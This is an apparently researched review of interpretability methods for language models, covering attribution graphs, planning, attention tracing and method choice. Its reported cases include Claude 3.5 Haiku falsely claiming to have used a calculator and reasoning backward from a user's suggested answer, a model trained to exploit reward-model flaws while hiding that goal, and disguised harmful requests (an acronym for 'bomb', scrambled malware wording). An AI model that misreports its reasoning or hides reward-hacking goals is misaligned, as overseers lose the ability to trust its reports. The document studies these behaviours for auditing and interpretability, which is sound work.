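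Swaps also worked across languages. Haiku can give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features in the language-independent part of the circuit were active on all three prompts. When the team replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. However, the team had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and only 10 of the 27 features were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

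### The same circuit made of neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for the state-capital circuit in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of the same kind. For the Dallas question, they kept every neuron whose estimated effect was at least 0.5 percent of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 that they excluded by hand from all the circuits. This left 257 neurons. They sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

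The researchers find it striking that the groups match the ones in Haiku, since the model and the units are both different. But they already knew the Haiku circuit when they chose the 23 neurons, and their account leaves out the other 234. The steering results are better evidence. For each group, the team multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in ways that fit the group's label. For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states.

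They also tested one neuron on all 50 questions. It had the largest effect of any neuron in the "say a capital" group, and its automatic description is *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*. They varied its activation from zero to twice the normal value. In most of the examples, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A single neuron can therefore control whether the model takes the second step, at least on questions phrased this way.

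### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model that writes poetry one word at a time could improvise the rhyme at the end of the line, or it could choose a rhyming word first and then write a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise. They gave it the opening "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph for the word "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". A separate graph for "like", in the middle of the second line, contained the same "rabbit" features. There they promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a".

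Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". The team also suppressed the features for both candidate words and activated a "green" feature from another poem, which affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the intended word 70 percent of the time. One "rabbit" line ended in "timid hare", so the feature seems to promote the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

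"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems it examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the dictionary may have had no feature for the word it planned.

### Tests of planning in open models

Other researchers have asked what should count as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model may represent a later word without planning for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model might already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", but "is" would come next whatever the capital was. They therefore set two conditions:

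- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it later than the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write words beforehand that prepare for it.

The first test gave Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is". If the model is going to output "accountant", it should output "an" first. All the models chose "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well on "an", and the two smallest models always chose "a".

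In the 14-billion model's graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had been wrong, while multiplying random features did not. This worked even in the 4- and 8-billion models, so the smaller models seem to have an undeveloped form of the same mechanism. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all other features constant, which means that the planning features promote "an" largely through later features, more than directly.

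Features similar to those for "an accountant" also appear for "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the number 1 comes next. Since "is 1" is hardly a fixed expression, this is evidence against the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one.

The result for couplets was weaker, with the 14-billion-parameter model rhyming about 60 percent of the time. To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and activated those for a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so the features influence a word several tokens later.

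To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the line written under this steering and the original line. They then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme when writing the steered line, it should have produced the rhyme more often there, but the success rates were about the same. The steering had changed the words in the middle of the line without making them a better lead-in. The circuits suggest that the model mostly uses the rhyme features at the end of the first line when it attends back to them near the end of the second.

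Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use different criteria. An SAE feature counts as planning for a later word if it meets both of these conditions:

- **Future-token encoding:** the word is among the tokens that the feature's direction promotes most strongly.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the planned word, and removes the planned word from the output.

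Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria for planning. The circuit for "habit" contained features for sounds such as "et" and others for compulsion, as in "had to grab", but features promoting "habit" itself affected the output only at the last word. Gemma-2-2B therefore improvised its ending, whereas another model had planned ahead when given the same couplet.

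The team then studied the first 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved correctly. They labelled 13 as planning, 11 as improvising, and 36 as neither, for instance because the supposed goal was already in the prompt or because steering produced nonsense. In one of the planning cases, the model had to build the largest number from a list of digits. A feature promoting "sort" was active before the model wrote its first line of code. When the team suppressed this feature, the program began with "max" instead, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests.

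The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It still planned in many of these, sometimes for the wrong token. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves planning but does not create it, though 24 problems are a small sample for that conclusion.

Some of the 13 cases are open to doubt. For a function that computes tetrahedral numbers, the earliest "planning" feature promotes the "2" in the formula's factor (n + 2) and is active on the word "find" in the instructions. The name of the sequence comes after "find", and the model can't attend to later words, so the feature can't yet reflect which formula the program needs. Subtracting the feature may change the program for some other reason.

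Hanna and Ameisen seldom found active planning features in Qwen models with under 2 billion parameters, whereas Nainani and colleagues report planning in a model with about 2 billion. The studies used different models and tasks, and Hanna and Ameisen think planning develops separately for each kind of task, starting with those that matter most in training. The studies also used different criteria for planning. Nainani and colleagues require only that some intermediate word changes, while Hanna and Ameisen require the intermediate words to suit the goal. The steered couplets met only the looser requirement. By the stricter standard, Haiku's "rabbit" line is still the clearest case of planning several words ahead, and nobody has published a similar test on a much larger open model.

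### Answering or declining to answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an obscure name, plays. The model replied that it couldn't find a record of such a person. In the graph, "can't answer" features promote this reply. They receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. Sports features promote naming a sport, but too weakly to change the reply.

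When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for him activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model said "Basketball". The team tested this by activating the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

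The same mechanism can explain some invented answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, the "known answer" features were inactive and the model declined without any intervention. Activating them made it invent a paper.

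This account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions needed activations far above normal. The account also covers only one kind of invented answer, in which a familiar name overrides the default, and the graphs don't show how familiar the name has to be to do so.

In one harmful request, a user disguised the word "bomb" as the initials of a nonsense phrase and asked Haiku how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, began to comply, and refused only in its next sentence. In the graph, separate features promoted each letter, but none combined the letters into the idea of a bomb before Haiku had written the word. Even then, the features for bombs didn't connect with the request for instructions. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, at ten times its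 later value, the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the word "bomb" raised the probability of a refusal to only 6 percent.

### Sentences that are ambiguous midway

"After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes the bill the thing that was signed, or with "was", which makes the bill the subject of a new clause. Linguists call the second kind a garden-path sentence because readers usually follow the first interpretation until a later word rules it out. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used SAE circuits to study how models process these sentences. Their output measure was the probability of a continuation that fits the first interpretation minus the probability of "was".

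In Pythia-70M, most of the features in the circuits detect single words, and some of these, such as one for "the", have no obvious connection with either reading. Features in later layers detect subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. To test these later features, Hanna and Mueller activated the subject features on "bill", set the object features to zero, and adjusted the end-of-clause features so that the clause would end at "signed". This reversed the model's usual preference for the first reading. They also reversed its preference in sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", where it normally favours the second reading. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

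On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active on the ambiguous sentences, so the model represents both readings at once. A classifier trained to predict grammatical relations from the model's activations also assigned moderate probability to both.

The circuits leave out much of the computation. The circuit for sentences about the guitarist has 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. The one for sentences about the politician has 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48, so it must lack features that counteract the ones it includes. A faithfulness close to 1 would require many hundreds of features.

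The circuits also fail to explain how a model answers questions about such sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the right answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Gemma-2-2B answered 83 percent of questions correctly for one sentence type and 71 percent for the other. But the circuits behind its answers shared at most 0.2 percent of their features with the circuits for the ambiguous sentences, and changing the grammatical features had little effect. The most influential features mainly promoted "Yes" or "No" in general, so it is unclear how the model reaches the correct answers.

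### Written reasoning and traced steps

The reasoning a language model writes out before an answer may not be what produced the answer. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described carrying the one, but the graph showed the parallel paths that compute the sum's rough size and last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three longer cases. In the first, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written in its reasoning. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The team couldn't rule out that a calculation took place in parts of the model the graph doesn't cover.

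In the third case, the user asked the model to multiply the same cosine by 5, and mentioned having worked out a final answer of 4. The graph showed features for 4 and for dividing by 5 leading to 0.8, the value that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.76. Suppressing the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. In the square-root problem, a suggested answer never changed the result. The graph didn't show why the model relied on the user's answer, and the researchers already had a good guess about what they would find.

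Shen, Tan and colleagues tried to detect such mismatches automatically in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026). Their method, CIE-Scorer, works through the written reasoning one sentence at a time:

1. Select a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence and what followed.
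2. Build a small attribution graph from these tokens, and use a trained neural network to compress it into a vector.
3. Make a second vector for the sentence by averaging the model's activations at layer 15.
4. Link the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of vector, with connections based on order and similarity.
5. Measure how badly the two networks match, and call the reasoning unfaithful if the mismatch exceeds a threshold.

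The measure in the last step is

d = min over π of Σ [α (A₁(i,j) − A₂(k,l))² + (1 − α) ‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖²] πᵢₖ πⱼₗ

X₁(i) is the vector for sentence i in the first network, and A₁(i,j) is the strength of its connection to sentence j. X₂ and A₂ are the equivalents for the second network. πᵢₖ is how much of sentence i the method matches with sentence k, and α balances connections against content. Training pushes d towards zero for reasoning that people have labelled faithful and above a set margin for reasoning labelled unfaithful.

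The table gives accuracy in percent for reasoning written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. CRV is an earlier classifier that also uses attribution graphs but traces every token.

| Method | Logic | Factual questions | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIE-Scorer | 69.0 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Language model as judge | 52.9 | 61.1 | 73.7 | 70.2 |
| Best method that alters the text or answer options | 57.5 | 67.8 | 72.4 | 46.4 |
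| CRV | out of memory | 68.0 | 63.0 | out of memory |

CIE-Scorer is wrong on between a fifth and a third of cases. On logic problems, its advantage over the language-model judge nearly disappears on the F1 score (60.8 against 59.4), which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A detector trained on one subject often worked reasonably well on another, but transfer to or from maths was poor.

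A more basic problem is that human annotators assigned the labels by looking for signs such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with people who read the text and who could have missed a mismatch as well hidden as the one in the cosine problem. The layer-15 vectors used to represent the written reasoning also come from inside the model. Shen and colleagues have shown that attribution graphs help predict the annotators' judgements, but a high score doesn't establish which steps the model actually took.

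### Hidden goals and newer models

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's responses during training. The model had learned not to reveal this goal. One feature represented the flaws and was active in all 100 short conversations the team tried. When they presented the same text without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one of the 100 cases.

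After listing some law schools, the model would add irrelevant advice, because its training data described a reward model that favoured such additions. It mentioned calling 911 in 42 percent of samples and encouraged the user to vote in 56 percent. Suppressing the features related to reward-model flaws reduced these figures to 6 and 0 percent, respectively. Those features explained less about the model's habit of recommending chocolate as an ingredient for soup. Ordinary cooking features had most of the influence there, so training had apparently also linked recipes to chocolate directly.

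The researchers knew about the hidden goal in advance. Lindsey and colleagues think graphs could help with safety audits when nobody knows what to look for, but they warn that the method would very probably miss important computations. They would count an audit that found no problem as only modest evidence that the model was safe.

Anthropic has since experimented with attribution graphs while assessing the alignment of a newer production model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's system card, released in February 2026, also lists SAE features and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) among the interpretability methods Anthropic tried. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the graphs to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, tracing how Gemma-3-4B handles visual arithmetic and a picture of a hand with six fingers. They ran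 their interventions on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, so the results don't directly confirm that the original model works the same way.

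## Mechanisms the graph does not show

An attribution graph can leave out the step that determined the answer. It treats attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't show why a head attended to one word and not another. It includes only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature being suppressed. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. Researchers have partial remedies for all three problems, with the most progress on attention.

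### Why "Sally"?

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completed with "Sally". In the resulting graph, features for the word "Sally" connect directly to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph shows that attention heads copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why they copied that word rather than another. The likely reason is induction, in which heads copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, here "Aunt". Earlier methods could show this mechanism in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be considered a step backward.

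Readers can fill in the missing step for induction because the mechanism is familiar, but this is much harder for a multiple-choice question. The team asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. Haiku chose B. The main path in the graph runs from a feature active on the tokens after "(B)" to the answer "B", and does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

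The researchers found by hand three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed they were crucial to the choice. They suspected that attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to the option with these features and copy its letter, but the graph couldn't confirm this. They found many other prompts for which holding attention fixed made their graphs "essentially useless".

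### Splitting an attention score into pairs

A head computes a score for each position it could attend to, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain these scores in terms of features. Leaving aside constant scaling, the score is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the position that is attending (the query), x_k is the residual stream at the position it might attend to (the key), and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Writing both vectors as sums of SAE features, with an offset and an error, and multiplying out gives

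score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms containing an offset or an error

where i runs over the features active at the query position and j over those active at the key position. Each term belongs to one pair of features, and together the terms add up to exactly the score.

Suppose a feature for the word "Aunt" has an activation of 2 at the second "Aunt", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles has an activation of 3 at "Sally". If vᵢᵀWvⱼ is 0.5, this pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score for "Sally". It adds nothing to the score for "visiting", where the second feature is inactive. If each position had 100 active features, a single head would have 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the pairs by the size of their contribution and read the largest.

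They also need to know which heads to examine. An edge between two transcoder features can span many layers, and the number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The contribution of a head to the edge from feature s to feature t, which they call its head loading, is

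aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Wₒ Wᵥ vₛ) · A

where A is the head's attention weight between the two positions. This has a cost. Without transcoders, edges that pass through an MLP block are no longer linear, so they may hold only close to the prompt under study.

### What the pairs explained

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found two steps. At "Sally", some heads attend to the previous word because "first name" features in the query match features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", in the key. These heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

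To test this, the researchers weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where certain heads, roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's total, used them to compute attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Other heads therefore probably compensate when some stop attending, much as the backup Name Movers do in GPT-2 small.

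For the question about the war, the pairs supported the earlier guess. The heads that carry the letter "B" tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C also gave results that fit this account. These features seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war, but error nodes hide most of the inputs from other words. We therefore know how the model selected the option it had marked as correct, but only roughly how it came to mark 1945 as correct.

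In another case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the fruit's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. In both graphs, the deciding features received input from similar features on "banana". The only clear difference was which attention heads carried that input. The researchers call one set concordance heads, which attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other discordance heads, which attend to it when the colour doesn't fit. An ordinary attribution graph hides this difference because each edge adds together the contributions of all heads.

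Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, and again there was no clear evidence that the model had first computed the sum. Checking an answer may therefore use a different mechanism from producing one.

The pairs explain each position's score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. If two positions have scores of 4 and 2, softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A pair of features that adds 3 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, even though it would rank near the top of both lists. A reader has to compare positions to find the pairs that affect the weights, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to do this. Some models also build word position into the score by rotating the query and key vectors, which complicates the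 formula.

### Wrong answers under a harmful purpose

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used the same technique to study why Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. Haiku answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when they put a statement of harmful intent before each question.

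The researchers considered three explanations:

- **The model no longer recognises the right answer.** A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93 percent of cases, so this explains few of the errors.
- **Attention selects the right answer and a later step reverses it.** The heads that normally select the right option often attended to the wrong one, which rules out a purely late reversal.
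- **Features related to refusal disrupt attention.** The pairs supported this explanation. A "refuse and redirect" feature in the query combined with "harm detection" features in the key to lower the attention score.

With two options, guessing would give about 50 percent. The 48.1 percent could mean that the harmful statement makes the choice nearly random, or that it reliably reverses about half the answers. The attention scores fit the first possibility better, because the two options received similar attention and the wrong one often received slightly more.

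Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads restored accuracy equally well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. A graph that holds attention fixed would have shown the model copying the wrong letter, but not the feature that caused it to do so.

The role of harm detection is less clear. Weakening a "harm detection" feature on the right option did not reliably restore the right answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent. The researchers suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over many features and layers. The SAE errors also interact with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways they haven't explained. The base model, before training as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful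 statements. It is unclear whether later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

### A head's behaviour outside one prompt

A name such as "answer selection head" describes what a head does on the prompts under study. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) introduces a tool that shows where a head attends across a large body of text and which pairs of features raise its attention scores. None of the examples where the answer selection head attended most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped the model classify sentiment and track speakers in dialogue. The researchers think it generally looks for content the model has marked as relevant and copies something stored there, but they have examined only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

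Other heads do several unrelated things. One early head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". In the examples, it appeared to link the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the team tried each year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

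The word at a position can also be misleading, because an earlier head may have written unrelated information there. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends to places that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences listing five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at the "a", because the passage was about a trip to Zambia. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

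In June, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia had made HeadVis available for 37 models, covering more than 36,000 heads. HeadVis makes heads easier to study but doesn't split them into simpler parts. A head compares many directions at once, while a transcoder feature reads one direction and writes along another. Luger and colleagues suspect that some heads can't be rebuilt from one-direction pieces.

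### Dictionaries for queries and keys

Another approach is to train a dictionary to reproduce attention. The post *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* describes two difficulties. Separate dictionaries for queries and keys can show which concepts a layer uses without showing which queries respond to which keys. Much of the variation in the scores also doesn't affect where a head attends. For instance, adding the same amount to every score changes no attention weight, so a dictionary trained to match the raw scores may use some of its features to represent details that have no effect.

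In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described query-key transcoders for GPT-2. One dictionary reads the residual stream and rebuilds the query vector q̂ of each head, and another rebuilds the key vector k̂. The reconstructed score is

ŝ = (q̂ · k̂) / 8

where 8 is the square root of the 64 dimensions in each head. Training judges the dictionaries by how well they reproduce the attention patterns of all the heads in a layer. Each uses about 10 to 20 active features per token, so a score contains at most a few hundred feature pairs. Together with separate transcoders for what the heads copy and for the MLP blocks, they are meant to replace every part of GPT-2's layers.

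People can already try a similar idea on Qwen3-1.7B. The OpenMOSS graphs on Neuronpedia include attention nodes from Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) and list the query and key features that lead each node to attend where it does. However, Lorsa is another trained approximation, so it has its own errors and may use a different mechanism from the original model.

Other researchers work more directly with the model's weights. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small groups of directions along which a query and a key must align to produce a high score. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a way to split the query and key matrices into simple pieces and measure how strongly each pair interacts. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes training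 a model further so that its attention becomes sparse. This leaves fewer connections to explain, but the explanation applies to the altered model.

### Tracing attention without a dictionary

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that traces attention in the original model. It needs only one forward pass, with no trained dictionary or contrasting prompt. ACC++ builds on attention-causal communication (ACC), which *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced to identify what one part of a model writes that causes a later head to attend to a particular word.

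ACC++ uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites a head's matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each piece compares one query direction, uₖ, with one key direction, vₖ, and σₖ is its strength. For a head that attends to a particular word, ACC++ then does the following:

1. Split the residual stream into the exact outputs of the token embedding and all earlier heads and MLP blocks.
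2. Measure how much each output contributes along each query or key direction. Each combination of an output and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
4. Remove them in order of rank until the weight falls below a threshold, and keep the removed signals as edges in the graph.
5. Repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that sent those signals.

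Step 4 recomputes the softmax after each removal, so it accounts for competition between positions. The resulting graphs are fairly small. For indirect object identification (IOI) in Gemma-2-2B, they average 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for the original ACC method.

Labels are harder to find. A language model described each signal from texts in which it was strong, and a judge then used the description to try to tell such texts from random ones. The judge did better than chance, which is a low standard, for 63 percent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three models.

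The signals show differences that a list of heads would miss. On IOI prompts in four languages, the models reused many of the same components but often sent language-specific signals between them. Li and Subramani found a similar contrast between components and features.

For the Dallas prompt, the ACC++ graph of Gemma-2-2B contains a path that moves information about "state" to the word "containing" and then matches "containing" with "Dallas". An ordinary attribution graph would treat those attention patterns as given. ACC++ has no error nodes because the outputs in step 1 add up exactly to the residual stream. The tradeoff is that each MLP block is a single node, so the graph can show that a block sent a signal but not how the block computed it, which is the part that transcoders describe best.

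### Features that stay inactive

A graph omits inactive features, even though their inactivity can matter to the output. In the known-entity circuit, Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, but features for familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features. A graph for the question about Michael Jordan's sport therefore contains the path to "Basketball" but not the suppressed "can't answer" features.

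Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from features that are active in every conversation. For the unknown Michael Batkin, nothing opposes this input and the activation is 3. For Michael Jordan, the known-entity features contribute −5, so the total is −2 and the activation stays at zero, which makes all the feature's outgoing edges zero too. In the graph, the feature therefore has no influence on the output, even though its inactivity allowed the model to answer.

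Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person or thing and the other about an unknown one, and looking at every feature that was active on at least one prompt in a pair. Adding such a feature to the Jordan graph as a target then reveals the incoming edge of −5. Ameisen and colleagues expect this strategy to be important in many future analyses.

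When built from contrasting prompts, the SAE circuits of Marks and colleagues automatically include inactive features. If a feature is 0 on the original prompt and 3 on the contrasting one, patching changes it by 3 and can reveal an effect. The single-prompt version sets every feature to zero, so it misses inactive features just as an attribution graph does.

To pair prompts, researchers have to guess what the model might otherwise have done. Comparing with the prompt about Batkin reveals features for declining to answer, but a different comparison might reveal features for another sport or for a harmful request. A large dictionary has tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. Attribution graphs are attractive partly because they don't require such guesses.

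Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search, which would ablate active features and note which inactive ones turn on. In the example above, removing the −5 would bring the "can't answer" feature back to 3. But if two known-entity features each contributed −5, removing either one would leave the total at −2, so the search would have to remove both at once to find the suppressed feature.

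### When the trail ends in error nodes

Haiku refused a request for malware that searches for passwords, even though the user had disguised the request by scrambling its letters and capitals. In the graph by Ameisen and colleagues, features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

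The dictionary was probably trained on little text like this and had few suitable features for it. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because attempts to get around a model's refusals often use strange text. More features, or further training on similar text, might help. A researcher can still patch the MLP outputs at the scrambled words to find out which of them affect the refusal, but patching won't show what those outputs represent.

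Before relying on a graph, it is worth checking how much of the influence comes from errors. The replacement score is the more useful figure for this, since the completeness score can look acceptable when the trail has almost disappeared. Suppose the output gets 0.9 of its input from a refusal feature and 0.1 from errors, while the refusal feature gets only 0.1 from the prompt's tokens and 0.9 from errors. Then

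replacement score = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

completeness score = (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.52

The graph explains most of the last step, but only 9 percent of the influence leads back to the prompt through features. Three further checks help:

- Use the score from before pruning to judge the dictionary, since a low score afterwards may only mean that the graph is small.
- Compare the score with those of ordinary prompts, using the same dictionary. If they are all low, the dictionary is weak in general. If only this one is low, the dictionary probably lacks features for this kind of text.
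- Look at the inputs of every feature on the path of interest. If one gets most of its input from errors, the graph can explain what that feature does later but not why it became active.

These scores measure only what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. They do not account for how the model computed its attention weights, or for inactive features. In a simplified graph for "Aunt Sally", where all the influence ran from the first "Sally" through features to the output, the replacement score would be a perfect 1, but the graph still would not show why the model attended to "Sally".

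## Choosing a method for a given question

Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and a researcher wants to know why it didn't write "is". The researcher could use "The key to the cabinet" as the contrasting prompt, and the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as the output measure m.

### Five answers to one question

Activation patching gives one score for the effect of each part of the model the researcher tests. For an attention head at the word "cabinet", the score is exact, but it doesn't show whether the head carries the subject's grammatical number or something else that differs between "key" and "keys".

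Attribution patching estimates the effect of activation patching for every attention head and MLP block at once. For Gemma-2-2B, it produces a ranked list of 234 components at each token position, without labels.

An SAE feature circuit would probably contain features for plural nouns at "keys", features that mark the end of a phrase at "cabinet", and features that promote plural verbs, since Marks and colleagues found all three for similar sentences. The researcher would normally build the circuit from many such sentences, so it describes how the model usually handles them.

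An attribution graph describes only this one sentence, and the features it includes depend on where the researcher starts tracing. A graph traced back from the logit of "are" can include features that promote verbs in general. These features raise the logits of "are" and "is" about equally, so they mostly disappear if the researcher traces back from the difference between the two logits. Neither graph shows why an attention head at "cabinet" moved information from "keys".

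A neuron circuit would contain a few hundred MLP neurons, some active on plural nouns and others active depending on whether the coming verb should be singular or plural. The researcher doesn't need a dictionary of features to find these neurons, but has more parts to label than in a feature circuit.

| | Activation patching | Attribution patching | SAE feature circuit | Attribution graph | Neuron circuit |
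|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | any chosen part | heads and MLP blocks | SAE features, error nodes | transcoder features, error nodes | MLP neurons |
| Contrast prompt | usual | usual | optional | not needed | optional |
| Trained dictionary | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Passes per prompt | one forward per part, plus recording | two forward, one backward | about ten forward and backward for each group of independent parts, plus edges | one forward, then one backward per node traced | two forward, one backward with RelP |
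| Effects | total | total, estimated | total, estimated | direct | total, estimated, with attention weights fixed under RelP |
| Model | original | original | original, with activations split into features and errors | rewritten for the prompt | original |
| What the answer leaves out | what the part represents | the same, plus parts the gradient misjudges | what the errors contain; features that both prompts share, if there is a contrast | why heads attended where they did; inactive features; what the errors contain | how attention moved the information; the meaning of many neurons |

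### Matching the method to the question

Patching is the best choice when the researcher has a specific hypothesis, for example that a certain head carries the subject's number to "cabinet". It takes a handful of passes and runs on the original model. Adding a second contrast makes the test more specific. If the head carries the number, replacing its output with the value from "The key to the cabinet" should lower m, but using the value from "The doors to the cabinet" should change m little. If both replacements lower m, the head probably carries something about the particular noun.

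Attribution patching suits a researcher who has no hypothesis and thousands of candidates, and who only needs to know where to look next.

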